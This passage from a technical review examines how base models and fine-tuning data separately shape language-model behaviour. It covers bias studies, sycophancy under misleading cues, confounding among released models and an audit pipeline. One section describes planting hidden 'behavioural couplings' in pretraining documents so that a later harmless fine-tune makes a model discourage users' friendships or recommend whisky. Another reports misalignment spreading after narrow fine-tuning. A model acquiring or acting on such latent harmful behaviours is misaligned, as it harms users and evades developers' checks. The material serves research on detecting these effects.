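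The interaction measures how far the effect of the dataset depends on the base model:

$$I=(Y_{AX}-Y_{AY})-(Y_{BX}-Y_{BY})=10-10=0$$

Dataset X adds 10 points compared with dataset Y, whichever base model it is used on.

Now suppose the rates for base model A are 45% and 25%, and both rates for base model B are 15%. The averages and the main effects are the same as before, but the interaction is 20 points. Dataset X adds 20 points to base model A's rate and nothing to base model B's, so the average effect of 10 points is wrong for both.

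The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If a dataset raises the rate from 1% to 2% in one model and from 10% to 20% in another, the interaction is 9 percentage points when measured as a difference, but there is no interaction when measured as a ratio, because the rate doubled in both models.

All four models have been fine-tuned, so comparing them with each other can't measure an effect that both datasets share. Suppose neither base model shows the bias before fine-tuning, but after training on either dataset, A shows it in 40% of answers and B in 10%. The main effect of the base model is then 30 points and that of the data is zero, even though neither model would show the bias without fine-tuning. The main effect of the data is zero because it measures only the difference between the two datasets. Measuring the effect they share requires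 a third column for the untuned models.

### Thirty-two cognitive biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design, which they call cross-tuning, to find out where cognitive biases in language models come from. Their base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is usually instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, which consists largely of multi-turn conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and whose examples each contain one instruction and one answer.

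The researchers trained each base model on each dataset with three seeds, which gave 12 models. To save computation, they used low-rank adapters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. When trained this way on its usual data, each base model still achieved at least 85% of the MMLU gain from its original fine-tuning.

The 32 biases include framing, loss aversion and stereotyping. Each test compares neutral prompts with prompts that contain something known to sway people. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of some equipment a manager would allocate to a new procedure, while the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1 and are positive when the model's answers shift the same way people's do.

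Itzhak and colleagues' tables suggest that the seed had a sizeable influence, although the paper describes it as small. Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds was between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the combination. The biases themselves were hardly larger. For OLMo trained on Tulu-2, they averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and the average standard deviation was 0.10. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias with its three seeds, while its MMLU accuracy was 51% every time.

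To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked whether models that shared a base model or a dataset lay closer together. Models with the same base model were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different ones 1.33. Models with the same dataset were 1.24 apart, and models with different ones 1.28. The silhouette score rates such a grouping from −1 to 1, where zero means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other. It was 0.104 for base models and 0.028 for datasets, and only the grouping by base model did significantly better than shuffled labels. When the researchers used scores for 6,000 separate scenarios instead, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for datasets, both significant.

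The patterns therefore followed the base model more than the data, but silhouette scores this close to zero mean that the groups overlap heavily. Individual biases also differ. Applying the formulas above to the seed averages of two of them, with OLMo minus T5 as the effect of the base model and Tulu-2 minus Flan as the effect of the data, gives this:

| | Belief bias | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
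| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| T5, Flan | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Effect of base model | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Effect of data | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Interaction | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Its scores, which the table gives for valid arguments only, differ by base model, with all six OLMo runs below zero and all six T5 runs above. Loss aversion scores differ by fine-tuning data, since every run on Tulu-2 scored higher than every run on Flan. This pattern may not hold more widely, because the original OLMo model, fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02 for loss aversion. Most of the other biases don't separate clearly by either base model or data.

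Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on this measure of belief bias and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. The bias appeared only after fine-tuning, with both datasets, and the base model determined its direction. One would expect this if fine-tuning revealed a tendency the models already had. The result also qualifies the paper's conclusion that biases originate mainly in pretraining, because this one would not have appeared without fine-tuning. The paper gives untuned scores for only three of its measures, so for most of the biases its data can't show whether fine-tuning created them, revealed them or left them unchanged.

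### How far two base models can take the argument

The conclusion rests on two base models and two datasets. More seeds would make the four averages more precise by shrinking the run-to-run term in the last section's variance formula, but the comparison would still cover only two base models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so we can't tell from this design which of these differences matters.

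The size of a main effect also depends on how different the chosen levels are. Tulu-2 and Flan both teach general instruction following. If one of the datasets had been insecure code, the effect of the data might have been far larger.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had already trained. Three started from Llama 2 7B and three from Mistral 7B, and their data was either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 for base models and 0.014 for datasets. This is encouraging, since these models had full fine-tuning with a variety of recipes. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if the true grouping came out best, chance would do as well one time in ten. (The next section covers how to adjust statistically for the base model when researchers have to work with whatever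 models exist.)

The study supports the narrower claim that differences in bias between models tuned on ordinary instruction data can depend more on the base model than on the dataset.

### Following a misleading hint

Comparing tuned models with their pretrained versions gives a different picture of where biases come from. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C or a worked example with the wrong answer. The pretrained and instruct versions of five models received identical prompts. The table counts the questions that each model answered correctly without the cue but got wrong with it, in the way the cue suggested. The figures for the instruct versions are approximate.

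| Model | Pretrained | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These are counts rather than rates. A pretrained model that handles the prompt format poorly gets fewer questions right, so it has fewer chances to change its answer. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the ratio is several hundred to one.

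Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained models already showed signs of the bias internally. They used a pretrained model's internal activations to predict whether the instruct model had followed or resisted the cue on each question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the presence of the cue improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. For direct suggestions from the user, the average improvement was larger, at 0.17. So post-training seems to have created most of the tendency in these families, possibly from a weak form already present in the pretrained models.

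The pretrained Qwen model already had the tendency, and post-training reduced it. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may be how the pretrained model acquired the tendency. The comparison can't test this explanation.

These results are compatible with the cross-tuning study. A bias can be absent from every base model, appear after any kind of instruction tuning, and still be stronger in some tuned models than in others because their base models differ. Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows whether fine-tuning was needed for the bias. Fine-tuning each base model on each dataset shows whether differences between the tuned models come from the base model or the dataset.

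### When neither step is enough

Earlier training and fine-tuning can interact so strongly that neither has any visible effect without the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such an interaction in *Behavioral Couplings*. They define a behavioural coupling as a link between two behaviours, so that fine-tuning a model on one also brings out the other.

Researchers used a language model to write 1,000 documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and talks people out of their human friendships. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,000 science questions with answers in the duck's voice, none of which was meant to discourage friendship. They did the same with two other characters, one who loves owls and acacia trees and one who is interested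 in quantum computing and plans to conquer humanity. They also ran the tests on gpt-oss-20B.

The table shows how often the behaviour that the later fine-tuning did not target, such as discouraging friendships, appeared across both models and all three characters.

| | No later fine-tuning | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0% | 0% |
| Documents | 0% | 23% to 93% |

In the case that reached 93%, the interaction is (93 − 0) − (0 − 0), or 93 points. The formulas also give each stage a main effect of 46.5 points, but this is just the average of its effect without the other stage (0 points) and with it (93 points). The 93 points can't be divided between the documents and the fine-tuning, because removing either one removes all of them.

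Tests run straight after the model was trained on the documents would have revealed very little. The untargeted behaviour never appeared, and Qwen's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 2.2 points. If a company then fine-tuned this model to give cheerful science lessons, the model would tell users to drop their friends, and the company would probably blame its own harmless data. Running the same fine-tuning on a second base model would suggest that the behaviour came from the earlier training on the documents.

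Other fine-tuning mostly left the behaviour hidden. When the science answers imitated Mickey Mouse or a schoolteacher instead of a duck, the Qwen model discouraged friendships in 4% and 0% of its answers, respectively. Across the three characters, the rate was 0% to 10% after such substitutes, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. A developer who checks a base model with one round of neutral fine-tuning could therefore also miss the coupling.

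Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents that linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. They made sure that no document mentioned both the whisky and the duck's voice, so searching the training data for documents that contain both behaviours would have found nothing. After fine-tuning on the duck's voice, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers.

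Testers can look for couplings with less effort by using prompts. When told to talk like a rubber duck, the document-trained Qwen model discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers, averaged over three wordings of the system prompt. The same prompts had no such effect on the model that hadn't seen the documents. However, testers still have to think of trying the duck's voice.

The error bars in this study cover repeated sampling from the trained models, not repeated training. That matters less than usual because the effect appeared in all six pairings of model and character and held with two other judge models. A more serious limit is that the documents made the link explicit. For the owl character, the instructions for writing them also included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree. The documents may therefore have taught part of the selectivity directly,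 and associations are rarely so explicit in ordinary text. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar couplings form in realistic pretraining data.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a milder interaction between earlier training and fine-tuning. It varied the mix of examples in a synthetic pretraining set before narrow fine-tuning on misaligned answers. As the share of one type of example rose from 32.5% to 100%, the rate at which misalignment spread to other subjects roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. The paper suggests that earlier exposure to misaligned answers affects how widely the effects of later fine-tuning spread, especially on tasks the model has not learnt well.

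### Editing the data and training again

Exchanging whole datasets shows that the data matter without showing which part of them does. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, offer a recipe for testing a particular suspicion about training data:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at a certain point in training.
2. Find the training documents that might be responsible, using a rule based on the suspicion.
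3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the checkpoint from before the model saw them, and repeat that stretch of training.

The difference between the original and retrained models is the effect of the edit. This method requires saved checkpoints, the training data in their original order, and the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights, which carries information from one step to the next). The researchers used OLMo 2, whose developers have released all three.

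Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether a model learns a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both Paris and France. They selected facts that OLMo 2 had just learnt, at two points in the training of both the 1B and the 7B model. Then they replaced every document in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both halves of a selected fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents). Accuracy on the selected facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half (17% to 44% of the total) stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed in either case.

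Documents that mention both names therefore help the model learn the fact, but other documents contribute too. These other documents are harder to identify because the larger edit changed so much of the data.

The study also found that repeating part of training with the same data and starting point gave different results. The researchers attributed this to noise from spreading the work over many processors, and ran each condition of this experiment five times. Fixing the training seed may therefore not be enough to make two large runs identical.

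The researchers built the recipe for pretraining but note that something similar could work for other stages. For fine-tuning, the starting checkpoint would be the base model. Fine-tuning is short enough that a researcher could usually repeat the whole run, and they wouldn't need a saved optimiser state because the optimiser normally starts afresh. The test questions would be those whose answers changed between the base and tuned models under several seeds, so that the search doesn't focus on changes that happened by chance in one run.

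Finding the responsible examples would be the hardest part. Insecure code and hostile life advice have few words in common, so a keyword search would not connect them. The rule would have to select examples by a property such as having an answer that could harm the user for no stated reason. The edit would then change the answers but keep the prompts and the number of examples, producing the same kind of control as the secure-code dataset described earlier.

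Reinforcement learning needs a different approach, because the model generates its own training answers. Editing those answers early in the run would change everything the model generated afterwards, so it would be simpler to edit the prompts or the reward.

### New knowledge and new manners of response

Two years before the work on couplings, a study had already edited instruction data to separate two things that fine-tuning might do. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, wanted to know whether instruction tuning helps by teaching a model new facts or by teaching it how to respond. They gave four base models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, with a few worked examples in each prompt. They took the answers as a record of what each model knew, and built three training sets of equal size for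 each model and subject:

- The harmonious set had questions the model had answered correctly, with the correct answers.
- The incompatible set had questions the model had got wrong, with the correct answers.
- The self-aligning set had the same questions as the incompatible set, with the model's own wrong answers.

All three teach the model how to respond, but only the incompatible set contains facts that are new to it.

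Models trained on harmonious data scored 11 to 15 points higher on average than models trained on incompatible data, depending on the type of test. The two sets contain different questions, though, and the harmonious ones are probably easier, which could explain part of the gap. The self-aligning and incompatible sets differ only in their answers. Surprisingly, training on the self-aligning set, which contains wrong answers the model already gave before fine-tuning, led to higher scores than training on the incompatible set's correct answers in 45 of 48 comparisons. On MMLU's history questions, for instance, Llama 2 13B scored 64.1% after training on its own errors and 46.1% after training on the corrections.

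In another experiment, Ren and colleagues put the necessary facts into the training prompts, so that the model could practise answering without having to learn them. This removed much of the harm, which supports the idea that the unfamiliar facts caused it. They concluded that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to use facts it learned in earlier training. That conclusion is reasonable for these models and this kind of training set, but the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning can't teach facts at all.

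In this design, the effect of a fine-tuning example depends on the base model's earlier training. The same question and answer can teach one base model a new fact but only give another practice in answering, so the researchers had to build a separate training set for each model. A company that moves its fine-tuning data to a newer base model should therefore measure the side effects again, even if the data hasn't changed.

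## Estimating effects from models already released

Fine-tuning each base model on each dataset requires new training runs, and testing models that other people have already trained takes much less computation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used about 10,000 processor hours to fine-tune 56 models and about 400 to test them. There are also many models to test. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, had scores on six benchmarks for 4,576 models when Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*.

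The drawback is that no researcher decided which model got which training. Each team chose its base model and data for its own reasons, and those reasons may also affect the scores.

### The base model as a confounder

A confounder influences both which fine-tuning a model received and how the model behaves. The base model is the obvious one. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the base model to the choice of fine-tuning, because a team that wants a mathematics model will probably start from a base that is already good at mathematics. A second arrow runs from the base model to the scores, because a tuned model inherits most of its abilities from its base. A third runs from the fine-tuning to the scores, and this is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Because of the first two arrows, fine-tuning and scores can be correlated even if fine-tuning has no effect on the scores.

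Here is an invented example with 200 released models and a test of instruction following.

| | Tuned on mathematics | Tuned on conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong base model | 80 models, average score 67 | 20 models, average score 70 |
| Weak base model | 20 models, average score 47 | 80 models, average score 50 |
| All models | 100 models, average score 63 | 100 models, average score 54 |

Overall, the mathematics models score 9 points higher than the conversation models. But among models that started from the same base, the mathematics models score 3 points lower, so training on mathematics instead of conversation seems to harm instruction following. The overall difference has the wrong sign because most of the mathematics models started from the strong base.

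Adjustment means comparing models within each base and then averaging the differences. The unit is now a released model instead of a prompt. If B is the base model, T is 1 for mathematics and 0 for conversation, and Y is the score, the adjusted effect is

$$\tau=\sum_b P(B=b)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=1,B=b]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=0,B=b]\bigr)$$

In the example this gives −3 points. To interpret that number as the effect of the data, we need three assumptions.

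The first assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounder, meaning that among models with the same base, nothing else influenced both the choice of data and the score. Suppose 60% of the mathematics teams tried many checkpoints and published the best one, compared with 20% of the conversation teams, and that this selection adds 5 points to a model's score. The mathematics models would then look 0.4 × 5 = 2 points better than they should, so an observed difference of −3 points would mean the true effect of the data is −5. A researcher who can't observe such habits can still calculate how strong their influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

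Estimates can also be biased by which models teams choose to release. If some kind of fine-tuning often makes models stop refusing harmful requests, and teams don't upload those models, the fine-tuning will look safe based on the models that were released.

The second assumption is overlap, which means every base model has some fine-tuned models of each kind. If nobody had fine-tuned the weak base on mathematics, any estimate of the effect on it would be a guess based on the strong base.

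The third is a well-defined treatment. "Tuned on mathematics" has to describe roughly the same training for every model, but the labels on released models are often imprecise. For example, the "instruct" label on Llama models covers several stages of training. Even the base model can be hard to identify. The leaderboard has a column for it, but the model listed there is usually a fine-tuned version of another model. Jin and colleagues had to infer the original base from other columns, which they did for 3,360 models.

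### Training on the test task

Researchers can't limit the comparison to models fine-tuned from the same base when the question is about the base models themselves. Pretraining is then the likely source of confounding, and developers often don't disclose what it included.

In a study first posted in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined one such confounder, which they call training on the test task. Developers increasingly plan pretraining with the tests in mind. Some add instruction data or question-and-answer templates, and others choose the text mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This gives some models more practice than others, though it isn't cheating, because the training data doesn't have to include the test questions themselves.

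The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted this regression:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. C is the compute used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C reaches c_e, then rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 if the model was trained after November 2023 and 0 otherwise, and ε is random error. The coefficient θ is the average accuracy advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same compute.

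That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

The table gives the gap on these and other tests in percentage points. ARC and HellaSwag normally test whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter.

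| Test | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, usual format | 0.1 | not reported |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, usual format | 1.2 | not reported |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The ARC and HellaSwag results help explain the gap. The newer models had almost no advantage in the usual format, but a large one when the same questions were multiple-choice. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have improved at multiple choice rather than learned more of the answers.

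A confounder like this can make almost any feature of a model look like a cause. When the researchers grouped the models by language instead of date, the models trained on both English and Chinese scored, at the same compute, 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than the mainly English ones. This gap also disappeared after the equal fine-tuning. Without that step, someone could have concluded that training on Chinese text makes models better at school mathematics.

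The problem also affects fine-tuned models. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones scored 6.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but they no longer led after all 36 had the same further training.

### Why equal preparation works

In the paper's causal graph, a model's training date influences its training compute and how much it was trained on the test task. Compute may also influence the amount of test-task training, and all three influence accuracy. Nobody can observe this amount, so researchers can't adjust for it in a regression. But anyone with the weights can change it, and fine-tuning every model on the task is meant to equalize it across models.

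Models that start with different amounts of practice still have different totals after the same extra practice, so the method also requires that practice stop helping beyond some point. Suppose practice can add up to 20 points, all within the first 50,000 examples. An older model with no practice scores 40%, and a newer one whose pretraining included 50,000 examples scores 60%. After training on 100,000 more examples each, both score 60%. If practice kept adding points at a steady rate, both models would improve and the newer one would keep its lead.

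The results fit saturation, since the older models gained a lot from the fine-tuning and the newer ones gained little. The researchers also tested the method on gaps they created by giving some of the older models one pass through the task data. These gaps were 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and further training for all the models reduced both to 0.6 points.

Fine-tuning could also have closed the gap by damaging the newer models. The standard learning rate did lower the accuracy of several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a lower rate for those. They also tried giving each newer model the best of five learning rates for its MMLU performance, without making the same adjustment for the older models. The gap was still only half a point.

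The evidence is firmer for MMLU than for GSM8K. A second regression estimates how much of the newer models' advantage doesn't come from practice. Both estimates are close to zero, but the standard error is 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K, so the GSM8K data are compatible with a remaining advantage of about 6 points.

A significant gap remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 after equal fine-tuning. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the training questions mostly had four. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the remaining gap to 1.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The gap may have remained because the training questions didn't match the test, although part of it could also be real progress.

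The same training helped older base models far more than newer ones, so subtracting each base model's own score doesn't remove the confounding. A dataset that was popular when base models had little practice will show larger gains on the leaderboard than a later dataset of the same quality.

Giving every model the same further training before comparing them is riskier when the outcome is a side effect, because that training could create or erase the behaviour under study. Further training on harmless data made most models more toxic in the study by Hawkins and colleagues, and it can also repair a misaligned model. Equal preparation is therefore better suited to comparing what models can do than how they behave by default.

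### Capabilities inferred from a leaderboard

Jin and colleagues used released models to ask whether improving one capability improves another. If so, fine-tuning a model for one skill could change a second skill as a side effect.

They assume that a few hidden capabilities produce all the benchmark scores. If x is the list of a model's six scores and z the list of its three capabilities, then

$$x=Gz$$

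where G is a table of weights that is the same for every base model. The capabilities also influence each other in a fixed order:

$$z_i=\sum_{j<i}w_{ji}z_j+s_i\varepsilon_i$$

The weight w_ji is the effect of capability j on capability i, and each non-zero weight is an arrow in the causal graph. Each ε term is an independent influence on one capability, such as a team's decision to train for it, and s_i is the strength of that influence. The causal order of the capabilities must be the same for all base models, though the weights can differ.

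The base model is a confounder here too, but it distorts the apparent relationships between capabilities rather than the relationship between the choice of fine-tuning and the scores. A strong base raises every capability, so if all the models were pooled, mathematics and instruction following would rise together even if neither affected the other. The researchers therefore analysed the fine-tuned versions of each base separately. For each base, independent component analysis, a standard technique, finds combinations of the scores that vary independently. A new algorithm then looks for the single table G and the single order that best fit all the bases.

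The first capability in the graph's order tracks scores on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and the researchers interpret it as general problem solving. The second tracks scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The third is almost identical to the score on MATH Level 5, a set of competition math problems.

The researchers named the capabilities after the analysis. The method can't completely separate a capability from those before it in the order, so they chose the version of each that best matched a single benchmark.

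The linear model summarises the scores well, with three components accounting for about 97% of the variation across the leaderboard. That supports the first equation but is little evidence for the second, because three components could summarise the scores even if the capabilities didn't affect each other linearly. A linear effect also seems unlikely when scores are very low. Llama 3 8B solves only 5% of the MATH problems, and better instruction following won't raise that score much if the model lacks the mathematical skill.

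The assumption of shared capabilities holds for only some base models. The researchers began with the eight most popular. They excluded Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B because the scores of models tuned from them had a clearly different structure, then dropped Qwen2 7B because the graph fitted better without it. The final graph covers two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. This is a reasonable way to find where a pattern holds, but the good fit is partly a result of the selection.

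### Testing the arrows with new training runs

If the arrow from instruction following to mathematics is causal, training a model to follow instructions should also improve its mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval. The scores below are percentages. The last column is the arrow's weight (0.27 for the Llama model and 0.54 to 0.59 for the Qwen models) times the rise in instruction-following capability, calculated roughly from the paper's figures.

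| Base model | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | Rise in MATH implied by the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 11 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | not in the graph |

MATH scores rose in both Qwen models, as the graph predicts, but by less than half the implied amount. Llama 3 8B, which is also in the graph, didn't improve. The paper presents these results as support for the arrow. They support its direction for Qwen, but a forecast of a new fine-tuning run based on the weights would have been badly wrong.

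The test may be biased against the graph, because a model trained on IFEval can learn that benchmark's particular requirements without becoming much better at following instructions in general. This would be another case of training on the test task, and the rise in score would overstate the gain in capability.

The paper also cites released instruct models, whose MATH scores rose further, from 29% to 55% for Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers excluded models specialised in mathematics, but an ordinary instruct model may still have been trained on plenty of mathematics, so the rise is weak evidence for the causal arrow.

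The same difficulty affects the graph. The method assumes that the influences on different capabilities are independent within each base model. If teams that add instruction data usually add mathematics data too, both scores will rise together and the method may draw an arrow between them. Public datasets often combine the two. Controlling for the base model doesn't help, because the confounder is the team's choice of data.

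Another problem is that the second capability gives large weights to both IFEval (0.93) and MATH (0.77). If these weights are taken literally, a fine-tune that added 10 points on MATH without changing this capability would have to lose about 8 points on IFEval, assuming the other scores stayed the same. Researchers could test this predicted side effect. Elcock and colleagues found a loss of instruction following after training on mathematics, which fits the prediction, though ordinary forgetting could also explain it.

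For now, the graph is best used to suggest which side effects to look for in a controlled run.

### Assigning the data mixture at random

A researcher who can do many small training runs can choose the data at random, so that nothing else influences the choice. In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did 512 training runs of Qwen2.5 0.5B on instruction data from five areas: coding, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and safety. For each run, they first drew a pool of candidate examples and measured its properties, such as writing style and difficulty. They then drew the proportions of the five areas at random and sampled 100,000 training examples in those proportions. This is an experiment because neither the pool nor any earlier result influenced the proportions.

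The method estimates how a model's average benchmark score responds to the mixture, given the properties of the pool:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,Z]\approx g(x)+\theta(x)^{\top}Z$$

x describes the pool, g(x) is the baseline score for that pool, and Z holds the logarithms of the five proportions. Each entry of θ(x) is the effect of giving one area a larger share. To estimate θ, the researchers predict both the score and the mixture from the pool's properties, then check whether differences from the predicted mixture go with differences from the predicted score. This procedure mainly reduces noise and allows the effect to differ between pools. The researchers present it as a way to remove confounding, but random assignment has already done that.

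Tang and colleagues used 64 of the 512 runs to test whether the model ranked new mixtures correctly. This check is somewhat lenient because they also used those runs to choose which pool properties to include. A more convincing test was training new models on the recommended mixtures. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 800,000 examples, one version of the method averaged 62.3 on the development benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. On held-out benchmarks, equal shares did better, 49.6 to 48.0. The team also applied the estimates to a different dataset and to Qwen3 4B, where the recommended mixture had the highest average of the seven methods tested.

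The researchers repeated the comparison with different amounts of data to guard against chance. This shows whether the result holds at other data sizes, but it can't replace training on each mixture with several random seeds when the differences are only one or two points.

The method optimises only the average. Compared with a mixture with equal shares, the recommended mixture raised the 7B model's coding score by 10.8 points and its safety score by 7.5, but lowered its knowledge score by 1.5 and its reasoning score by 1.7. The same 512 runs could give a separate estimate for each of these outcomes.

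### Output formats and 43 results out of 48

Random assignment removes confounding, but a study can still be too small to find an effect. One example is *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which studied prompting and involved no training. GPT-4o answered reasoning questions in plain text or in a structured format (JSON, XML or YAML).

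Accuracy went up with some formats and down with others. The researchers argue that such coarse scores are misleading, because their causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. But they chose the format themselves and kept the questions the same, so the difference in accuracy was already a causal estimate, and their analysis mostly adds a significance test.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight datasets and three formats), each counted once at the 5% significance level and once at the 10% level. Format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. If format never mattered, we would expect about one significant result at 5% and two at 10% by chance. The significant results are therefore weak evidence that format matters, though the other results don't show that it has no effect.

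How small an effect could the study have found? Suppose a change of format alters whether the answer is correct on a share d of the n questions. With one prompt per question, the smallest effect that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about

$$2.8\sqrt{d/n}$$

With d at 10%, the datasets whose sizes the paper gives compare like this:

| Questions | Smallest effect likely to be detected |
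|---|---|
| 40 | 14 points |
| 150 | 7 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 1,782 | 2 points |

Yuan and colleagues pooled results from five versions of the prompt, which might cut these figures by a third at best. On the 40-question dataset about operating computer networks, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%. The p-value was 0.179, so both scenarios count among the 43 with no effect. On a set of 200 programming questions, YAML lowered accuracy by 4 points with a p-value of 0.051, which counts as an effect at one significance level but not at the other. A company that cares about a 4-point loss would learn more from a confidence interval than from either classification.

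The tests did find large effects. On a task that involves tracking swapped objects, JSON lowered the accuracy of the newer GPT-4.1 from 98.5% to 85.9%.

The study also shows how adjusting for the wrong thing can hide an effect. Small models often failed to produce the requested format, and the first analysis left those questions out. In that analysis, JSON seemed to lower Phi-3.5 mini's accuracy only from 91.9% to 88.9%, which wasn't significant. When the researchers kept every question and counted badly formatted answers as wrong, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 71.1%. This larger drop may exaggerate the loss of reasoning, but the first analysis excluded questions because of failures that the format itself caused. Discarding answers that the scoring program can't read can hide the effects of fine-tuning in the same way.

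## Finding side effects that nobody thought to test for

Every measurement described so far uses outcomes that somebody chose in advance. Elcock and colleagues chose fifteen. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not include sycophancy, which turned out to be the outcome that mattered. A longer list helps, but it can only contain side effects its writers have thought of. The alternative is to compare the two models' answers before deciding what to measure.

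In their 2023 research agenda on "supervising AIs improving AIs", Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler expected language models to select and rewrite more and more of the data that trains later models, so that a small bias could grow with each round. For example, a model with a slight bias against some group might delete texts favourable to that group as "factually implausible", and the next model would learn from what was left. They described several other ways for behaviour to drift, but said that nobody can predict all such problems in advance. One of their two main projects was therefore to find scalable methods of tracking behavioural drift.

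### The audit pipeline of 2026

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a procedure for comparing a model before and after a change such as fine-tuning. It has six steps:

1. Sort the prompts into groups. The study used three collections. Persona has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits, such as agreeableness, and each prompt asks whether the model would say the statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. The Persona traits served as groups, and an algorithm sorted TruthfulQA into 15 groups by meaning and BOLD into 50.
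2. Give both models the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and collect free-text answers of up to 112 tokens.
3. For each group, show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model and have it write a short description of how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Show a second language model the hypothesis and one new answer, without revealing which model wrote it. This judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The new answers come from prompts that GPT-5 did not see.
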